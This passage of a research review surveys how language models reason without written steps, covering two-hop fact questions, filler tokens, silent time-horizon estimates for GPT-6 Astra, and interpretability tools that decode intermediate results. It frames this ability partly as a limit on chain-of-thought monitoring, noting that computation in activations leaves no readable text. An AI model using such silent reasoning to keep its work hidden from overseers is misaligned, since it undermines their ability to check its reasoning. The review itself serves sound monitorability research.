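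Llama also did better when the facts were in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other chains. It had not been trained on these facts, so it could not have learned a link between the two ends of a chain. The model doesn't have to retrieve anything from memory here, and attention can go from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing within the text.

The most convincing success came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. Llama had already learned these facts about Scala in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time.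 It answered the combined question without writing any steps about 20% of the time.

Twenty percent is far above the same model's score with two invented facts. If all of these successes involved real facts that the model had learned, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have combined, a compositionality gap of about 70%. Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts cannot produce this result, which is nearly right, with one possible exception. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's name doesn't hint at Scala, but in another of their examples she comes from Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so the name may hint at the country.

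An earlier version of this work called the failure a "two-hop curse", a poor name for a failure that goes away when one of the facts is real. The later version is more careful. Balesni and colleagues warn against concluding from the experiments with invented facts alone that language models can't combine facts silently at all, and therefore have to write down any reasoning that matters. They also warn against drawing the opposite conclusion from scores on real questions alone, since memorized answers can make those scores misleading. They leave open why one real fact makes such a difference.

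### Why the second fact matters more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on random facts, each linking one made-up item to another. Every fact appeared in training on its own. Some facts, here called practiced facts, also appeared as parts of two-hop training questions. The rest, here called isolated facts, did not. The test questions combined facts in ways that had not appeared in training.

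| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect after long training |
| Isolated | Practiced | Clear gains, later in training |
| Practiced | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The network could handle an isolated fact in the first position but not in the second, and longer training did not help. This failure is more informative than the chance-level scores that Chang and colleagues reported for questions outside coverage, because here the network had learned every fact it needed.

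Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what the upper layers learn. When a network answers "What is the capital of Texas?", its lower layers find Austin and its upper layers only turn that result into an output. When it answers the question about Dallas, the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers must look up the capital. If the network saw the fact about Texas only on its own during training, its upper layers never learned to do this lookup. The fact is stored in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the network finds Texas.

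This is close to an earlier speculation by Balesni and colleagues that a model learns Hay in one form, as an answer, but needs it in another, as a question.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two repairs. First, they trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, supplied as activations instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. Second, they built a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice and uses the output of the first run as the input to the second. Any fact stored in those layers is then available for both lookups. The looped network did well on all four combinations.

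Looping has the same effect as writing "Texas" down, since it returns the result to the first layer, but it leaves no text.

The results also fit Llama's success with half-invented chains, in which the invented fact about Nadia came before the real fact about Scala. Llama had probably practiced using what it knew about Scala after identifying the language indirectly, because its original training text offered many occasions to do so. If this is right, the order of the facts should matter. A model that learned an invented second fact, such as a made-up favorite programming language for Yoko Ono, should fail to name the favorite language of John Lennon's wife without written steps. Balesni and colleagues describe their finding as if either fact could be the real one, but in their experiment the real fact always came second.

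Small networks trained on random symbols differ greatly from commercial models, which are trained on most of the web and so get practice with many facts. The failure should therefore be rarest for common knowledge, which is where newer models have improved.

### Questions about Tesla's age and state flowers

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. One two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question is about the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered this question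 correctly.

The numbers make these questions good because an age leads to an element or a state only when the question says so, and there is no reason for a document that mentions both Pushkin and goldenrod to connect them. Greenblatt also chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. He avoided steps that only give another name for something. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may read it as his name, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

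Greenblatt tested the models with and without filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

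The Gemini scores are less reliable than the Claude scores because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the beginning of the model's answer, showed it 20 solved examples, and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual setup could have made the model perform worse. On the other hand, the scores would be much too high if the model sometimes reasoned in text that OpenRouter, the service Greenblatt used to reach it, failed to pass on, though he considers this unlikely.

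#### What filler can and can't add

It is surprising that adding a count to 300 to the prompt helps a model name a state flower, because filler, like a longer question, adds positions but no layers, so it can't make room for a longer sequence of steps. Perhaps the network runs the same lookup at many positions, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Repeating the question five times helped about as much as filler. Other researchers have trained models specifically to use filler tokens, but Greenblatt only added them to the prompt.

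The filler numbers are the same for every question, so they can't encode Pushkin's age or the name Nebraska. Whatever the filler contributes happens in the model's activations, which a reader of the text can't follow.

#### Recalling facts and joining them

These scores measure accuracy rather than the compositionality gap, so some errors must come from facts a model didn't know or couldn't retrieve. When Greenblatt used only facts he thought were better known, Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, which may have been a chance effect of changing the prompt. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is especially good at remembering who won which award, and that the original questions used more of these facts.

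He also removed the need for recall by giving Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as one listing the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. With the tables and the question repeated, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It could therefore usually complete four hops without written steps when it didn't have to recall the facts.

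In another test, models had to add several recalled numbers, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A network can look these up at the same time because none depends on another. Models did better at adding a given number of facts than at following a chain of the same length, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Doing many lookups at once seems to reduce accuracy by itself.

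The clearest sign that models have trouble combining facts comes from two questions that Leo Gao, an AI researcher, posted on Manifold, a prediction market, in January 2023. He expected that future models would still struggle to do this without writing out the steps. The first question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The second asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

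Greenblatt wrote a larger set of questions of each kind. Opus 4.5 gave the right sum 85.7% of the time but named the right element only 7.3% of the time. Gemini scored 89.0% and 36.0%. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but that can't explain such a large difference. Opus 4.5 surely knows that element 82 is lead. It could calculate 82 and write it as an answer, but it could rarely use 82 to look something up. The small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained failed at the same step.

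### Contest mathematics without working

Mathematics problems are a harder test than chains of trivia questions because the solver usually has to decide what the steps are. Researchers often summarize the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for problems of which the model solves half. Even a model with a ten-minute time horizon answers almost at once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, measured how hard a problem models can solve without writing out any steps (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). According to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most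 about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems were.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent estimate from September 2026, reached a similar range with a different method. The researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of questions they had already used for an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. They told the model to give its answer as the first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Here are some of Astra's scores next to those of GPT-5.5, released earlier that year.

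| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups, up to ten long | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual patterns given as text | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The competition problems, labeled "ryan_math", seem to be the ones Greenblatt collected for his study of filler tokens in mathematics. That study found that filler or repetition helped recent models with these problems too. Astra's score also rose, by about 12 points, when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. But on one set of numerical questions, even ten extra tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

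GSM1k is a set of grade-school word problems written to resemble GSM8K. In 2024, models that wrote out their steps scored about 95% on problems of this type, and Astra now scores slightly higher without writing any steps. For school mathematics, the best models no longer need the written steps that earlier tests examined.

#### How firm are the 40 minutes?

The overall time horizon is less certain than the individual scores because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, and a curve fitted to scores that are nearly all perfect doesn't show where they would start to fall. The curve fitted to the original short-answer questions gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers didn't believe this, so they added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get none of them right, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. They settled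 on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

Adding imaginary failures to the data is unusual, and a commenter objected to it. The researchers answered that, without written steps, Astra would almost certainly fail at problems that take people a day or more, and that it already fails at some short ones. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary problems, the estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. When they instead left out the sets with near-perfect scores, the estimate was 9 minutes.

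On the competition problems alone, the point estimate was 15 minutes and the likely range was 17 to 41 minutes, depending on how one treats the uncertainty in the fit. AISI's figure is at the top of this range. The September post quotes an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes, also for mathematics only.

All these numbers are for problems that the model gets right half the time. For problems that Astra solves without written steps 80% of the time, the same method gives a time horizon of about a minute and a half. The time horizon also varies by task, from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than an hour for some others. A KenKen grid has to satisfy many rules at once, and a wrong entry often forces the solver to go back, which is hard to do without notes.

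Even so, the change since GPT-5.5 was large. The same method had put that model's silent time horizon at 3 minutes, though with wide uncertainty. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that silent time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

#### Better prediction, better silent reasoning

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on where this ability comes from. They found that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity after pretraining falls. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the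 network's design also improved silent reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what its finished version can do without writing. If this holds, silent reasoning is not a special skill that a developer can decide to leave out. It comes along with the general improvement that every developer is trying to achieve.

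One of the design changes may be looping. draganover cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly. That would explain its perfect score on chains of ten lookups, since looping let the small networks of Zhang and colleagues use any fact in either position. It would also raise the limit on silent steps, which would depend on the number of repeats as well as the number of layers.

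### Decomposition or better recall?

A model trained on more text recalls more answers, so rising scores could in principle come from recall alone. There is now strong evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model has stored the answer to the whole question. No document links Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of her favorite programming language, and few if any link Pushkin's age to the goldenrod. The first case is more certain because the researchers made up the fact, but it comes from a much weaker model with a much lower score.

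Better recall could still explain the improvement in another way. A two-hop question needs two successful lookups, so a model that retrieves each fact more reliably will answer more of these questions correctly even if it is no better at combining the facts. If this is the explanation, accuracy should fall at a predictable rate as chains get longer. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right. If both lookups were equally reliable and nothing else could go wrong, each would succeed about 77% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6). Three lookups would then all succeed 46% of the time, and four 36%.

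Gemini actually got 34% of three-hop questions right and scored near chance on four-hop questions. Without filler, the same calculation predicts 31% for three hops, but Gemini scored 18%. For Opus 4 with filler, it predicts 17%, but the model scored 7%. The comparison is rough because longer questions may involve harder facts. Still, unreliable recall alone would not make accuracy fall from 34% to near chance with one more hop. The network seems to have run out of layers, which would be expected if it carried out the steps one after another, but not if it only remembered the answers.

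The question is more open for the mathematics. A contest problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to find, even if the calculation that follows is short. A model that has seen thousands of contest problems could, like a human expert, recognize the type and recall the idea, leaving only a few steps to compute. The 40 minutes would then measure how much searching the model avoided by remembering. The model would be recalling a method rather than an answer, and it would still use decomposition for the remaining steps.

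Researchers could separate the two with methods they already use on written solutions. They could change the numbers in the contest problems, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did for school problems, and see whether Astra still answers correctly without written steps. Or they could find problems that take people just as long but consist entirely of routine steps. Existing scores hint at how the second test would turn out. Astra is much weaker on Sudoku and KenKen, where knowing the method saves very little work, than on competition mathematics. It scores perfectly on ten chained lookups, where there is presumably nothing to remember if the prompt supplies the links. So Astra can do real step-by-step work without writing it down, at least when each step is simple and the next one is always clear.

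## Intermediate results found inside the network

When Gemini 3 Pro names a state flower from Pushkin's age at death, the best explanation is that it silently works out the age and the state, but this conclusion comes from ruling out the alternatives. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for these intermediate results directly. They first decode the activations, translating the numbers at some layer into words, to see whether an intermediate result is there. Because a network can contain information it doesn't use, they then change that result in the activations and see whether the answer changes to match.

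### The Dallas question as a graph

Most neurons, the individual values that a multi-layer perceptron computes, respond to several unrelated things, so intermediate results are hard to identify from them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the Dallas question through a substitute network, which the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. They trained it to imitate the perceptrons of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, and correction terms make up for its errors.

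An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the next word. It estimates what the network did, unlike the computation graph for 7 × 49, which showed the steps a procedure should follow. The full graph is too big to read, so the researchers removed the parts that had little effect on the answer and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

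In the graph for the Dallas sentence, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model likely to name a capital. Together with the Texas features, these raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that don't go through Texas.

Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

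| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weakened, but Texas hardly changed |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | The model answered "Sacramento" |

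The researchers found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in features for places that weren't US states sometimes required activating them more strongly.

The last result is the most convincing because the sentence still contained "Dallas", so the direct connections should still have favored Austin, but the route through the state outweighed them. The result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention and suppressed features well below zero instead of just setting them to zero.

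The method worked well on only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand each graph. The Dallas case shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it out, but not how often models do so. Other groups can now look for more cases because Anthropic has released the software for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations.

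### When the first hop comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 two-hop questions and ran six open models on them. They tried to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, they also gave the model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If it answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model.

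They decoded the activations with Patchscopes, a tool that uses the model itself to translate them. They copied the activation at the word "Imagine" into a second prompt, where it replaced the final "x" in a list of names with short descriptions. If the activation encoded John Lennon, the model would tend to continue the list by naming and describing him.

In the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (such as John Lennon) first became readable at the end of the phrase describing it, at layer 8.9 of 32 on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the question, at layer 13.5 on average. In the other five models, the bridge entity also became readable before the answer.

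This order suggests that a model may fail because it identifies John Lennon too late for the remaining layers to look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. In a method called back-patching, they copied an activation from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer and let the network continue from there, which gave it another chance to use the layers in between. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

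That figure is an upper limit on what back-patching could repair, because the researchers picked the best pair of layers after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and some of them may succeed by luck. The result still fits what Zhang and colleagues found with looped networks. Going through the same layers twice let those networks combine facts that an ordinary network could not.

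The evidence that late resolution causes the failures is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Patchscopes also found the bridge entity in only 46% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the same share as in those it answered incorrectly. For the other correct answers, either Patchscopes missed the entity or the model reached the answer some other way.

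Pan and colleagues describe a later study in which Yang and colleagues used the same tool to distinguish between these possibilities. The bridge entity appeared when models combined the two facts, but not when the question allowed a direct association between its first and last items. Removing questions that allowed such associations cut performance to nearly a third.

### Answers that appear before the middle steps

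If each hop used its own band of layers, the three bridge entities in a four-hop question would become readable in order, followed by the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops. They read the first bridge entity at the end of the question's subject and the answer at the end of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable in questions the models answered correctly.

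| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, the order matched what Biran and colleagues found. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer became readable before even the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. In GPT-J, an older model, the first bridge entity became readable first, on average, at every question length, although on three-hop questions the answer became readable slightly before the second bridge entity.

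Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related items at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. The words near the end of a question can trigger recall of a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain of reasoning, which the researchers compare to intuition.

However, an answer that is readable early may not affect the output. To measure this, Liu and colleagues replaced activations at different positions with ones from a run in which they had scrambled the subject of the question. Replacing early-layer activations at the end of the question did more damage than replacing them at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. The early answer therefore seems to have mattered little in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion.

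An answer that appears early could also simply be a guess. If a long question ends by asking for a continent, there are only a few possible answers, so an early layer could contain the right one before the model has completed the hops. The four-hop result for Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out some of the noise that Patchscopes produces in early layers, but this filtering doesn't distinguish a good guess from a finished calculation. Their results give good reason to doubt that models always do one hop per band of layers, but they are weak evidence that models skip the hops.

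### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed another way to decode activations and used it on much larger models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

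Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. E stands for the average over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data. The result is a matrix for each layer that converts an activation into its typical effect on the last layer. The model's own output step then turns that effect into words:

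lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the numbers, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the most probable tokens.

The averaging makes unwritten steps visible. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the activations for a spider push the model toward "8". But few texts ask about legs, so on average those activations make the word "spider" more likely at some point. When the researchers applied the lens to the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

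#### Swapping the middle step

Each token has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could exchange one concept for another:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", c contains the amount of each in the activation, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If the activation has 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the formula removes 4 units of spider, adds 4 of ant, and leaves everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

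They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping spider for ant took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping 8 for 6, so the model was still using the animal to find the number of legs. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

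Another experiment shows why decoding needs a causal test. For 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues represented each middle item without using the lens, by averaging activations from different prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that a few of the lens's directions could account for and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from reaching the first part. Most of what the network encodes about the middle item therefore has little direct effect on the answer.

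The lens also showed steps in the right order on a longer problem. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each value affected the result. Step-by-step computation predicts this order, but Liu and colleagues did not find it on long factual questions. The difference may come from the models, or from the tasks, since a model can't guess 49 from the form of the question.

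#### Removing the middle steps

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was already likely to write next, to avoid erasing the answer itself. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, but under the heaviest suppression it got almost none right. It still did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, so the suppression had not just made the model worse at everything.

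The most informative result came from school word problems, where suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that a model has less need to hold steps in its activations when it writes them down. This is good evidence that written steps can do the same job as steps held in activations.

#### What the lens can miss

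An empty lens reading doesn't show that a step is missing. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. This required tracking the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently use a count in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

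When a model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, replacing its internal representation of Spanish with that of French changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

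The lens also lacks directions for concepts that don't fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. Swaps fail fairly often too. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers in activity that the lens can't read, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Researchers have needed to look at smaller parts of the network to see how models do arithmetic.

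### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92, and features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model writes "95".

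The model's explanation of its own calculation gave the school method, in which the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so the ones digits must be added first. The traced calculation had no carry. Its estimate covers the whole sum, so the two routes can run in parallel, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers.

The method works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. Otherwise, the nearest number with the right last digit is the wrong one. If the sum is 95, for example, an estimate of 89 would give 85. That accuracy is fairly easy to reach for two-digit numbers. A single estimate of the sum of two twenty-digit numbers would still have to be within 5, which is almost exact at that size, so long sums need some way of handling carries.

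The model also uses the last-digit route outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time of 6 minutes past the hour. In a citation, the same feature helped predict the year in which a journal published its 36th volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

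The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally make it write "9". But other features that detect a longer expression pass the 9 on to the multiplication, and the model answers "27".

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at single neurons in four open models and found many more rules of this kind. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama 3 8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token.

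The first experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from other problems, such as 21 + 17, into one component at a time. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, moved the numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 on, the multilayer perceptrons built up the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the answers right.

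Many of these neurons follow recognizable rules. One is active in subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to one of the two input numbers and pass information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call each rule a heuristic and the whole collection a bag of heuristics, because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

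A few loose rules can together single out one number. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes those from 130 to 165, and a third promotes those ending in 8. The only number all three promote is 158. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, each with a small effect.

The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic. They matched a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicted. They used only problems that the models got right, so the results help explain how the method succeeds but not how often it fails.

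They conclude that the models neither memorize arithmetic nor use an algorithm. The claim about memorization is convincing, because there are about half a million addition problems with whole numbers and a sum of at most 1,000, far too many for a few thousand neurons to store one each. The claim about algorithms depends on what counts as one. Checking a fixed set of rules and adding up the results is also a procedure, though it doesn't work for arbitrarily large numbers. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,800.

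### Do many small rules count as steps?

Claude's method for 36 + 59 counts as decomposition because it uses two partial results, "near 92" and "ends in 5", and changing them changes the answer. It is also a shortcut because it skips the carry that the school method requires. It can be both because skipping a step in one procedure may just mean following another.

The neurons in Llama 3 are harder to classify. "Between 150 and 180" is also a partial result, but no single partial result is necessary, and none depends on another. This is closer to recognizing the answer from many clues than to working it out. By contrast, Opus 4.5 follows a clear sequence when it computes 21 and then uses it to get 42, regardless of how it does each addition or multiplication. A bag of heuristics could carry out each operation while the network as a whole solves the problem step by step.

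In practice, it matters more whether the rules respect the structure of the problem. In a 2025 study described by Pan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps often ignored the order of the numbers, as if 10 − 8 and 8 − 10 were the same. This was good enough for problems that always followed one template, but performance collapsed when the statements in a problem were shuffled. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on strings of letters had a similar weakness with operations whose order mattered.

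A model like this may well compute partial results on the way to its answer, but they are the wrong ones for any problem in which order matters. So finding intermediate results inside a network isn't enough to predict how it will do on new problems. Researchers also have to find out what those results are and how the model combines them.

### From memorizing to combining facts

Two-hop questions allow a clearer contrast because a network can either store the answer to each question or store the separate facts and combine them. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to see which method they would learn. According to Pan and colleagues, the networks first memorized the answers and learned to combine facts only long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training questions. This delayed learning is called grokking. GPT-3 did not show it when Dziri and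 colleagues trained it on multiplication.

Inside the network, a part that combined facts gradually replaced the part that stored whole answers. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights (the numbers it learns). Weight decay favors solutions that work with smaller weights.

How soon the change came depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to separate facts in the training data. To see roughly why, suppose there are 100 facts. To combine them, the network has to store each one twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second, which makes 200 items regardless of the number of questions. If it memorizes the answers instead, it stores each fact once plus one answer per question. That takes less storage than combining if there are 50 questions (150 items), but more if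 there are 400 (500 items).

Abramov and colleagues found in 2025 that natural text often contains too few connections between facts to reach the ratio needed for the change. Adding artificial examples of combined facts could raise the ratio enough. A low ratio may partly explain why Llama and GPT-4o couldn't join two invented facts in experiments by Balesni and colleagues, though those models were given hundreds of combined examples and only a short period of extra training.

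In another 2025 study that Pan and colleagues cite, Yao and colleagues found that the training data required grows exponentially with the number of hops in the chain. If one more hop multiplied the requirement by ten, going from two hops to four would multiply it by a hundred. Ordering the training examples from easy to hard greatly reduced the amount needed.

Even after the change, the networks don't combine every fact they know. In 2025, Ye and colleagues described three stages: the networks first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of the kind they had practiced, and much later made some progress with facts they had seen only individually. The second hop remained the obstacle, as it did in later experiments by Zhang and colleagues. At the second stage, middle-layer activations for the same bridge entity became more similar across questions, forming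 clusters. The networks that Chang and colleagues trained also formed such clusters.

Large models probably don't switch from memorizing to generalizing all at once. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that during large-scale pretraining, models make this switch at different times for different subjects, depending on how hard the subject is and how varied the data is. A model could therefore combine facts about cities and states while still relying on stored answers about musicians and their spouses. That would help explain why accuracy on two-hop questions varies so much by subject, and it means that a circuit found for one question may not exist for another.

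## Models trained on corrupted or meaningless reasoning text

The suppression experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that written steps can substitute for steps held in the activations. But their meaning may not be why they help, because each extra token also gives the network another position to compute at. A chain of thought might therefore help even if its words were nonsense. Researchers have tested this by training models on rows of dots, or on reasoning from a different problem.

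### Dots in place of written steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero when you add each column of digits separately and keep only the last digit of each total. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers work because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

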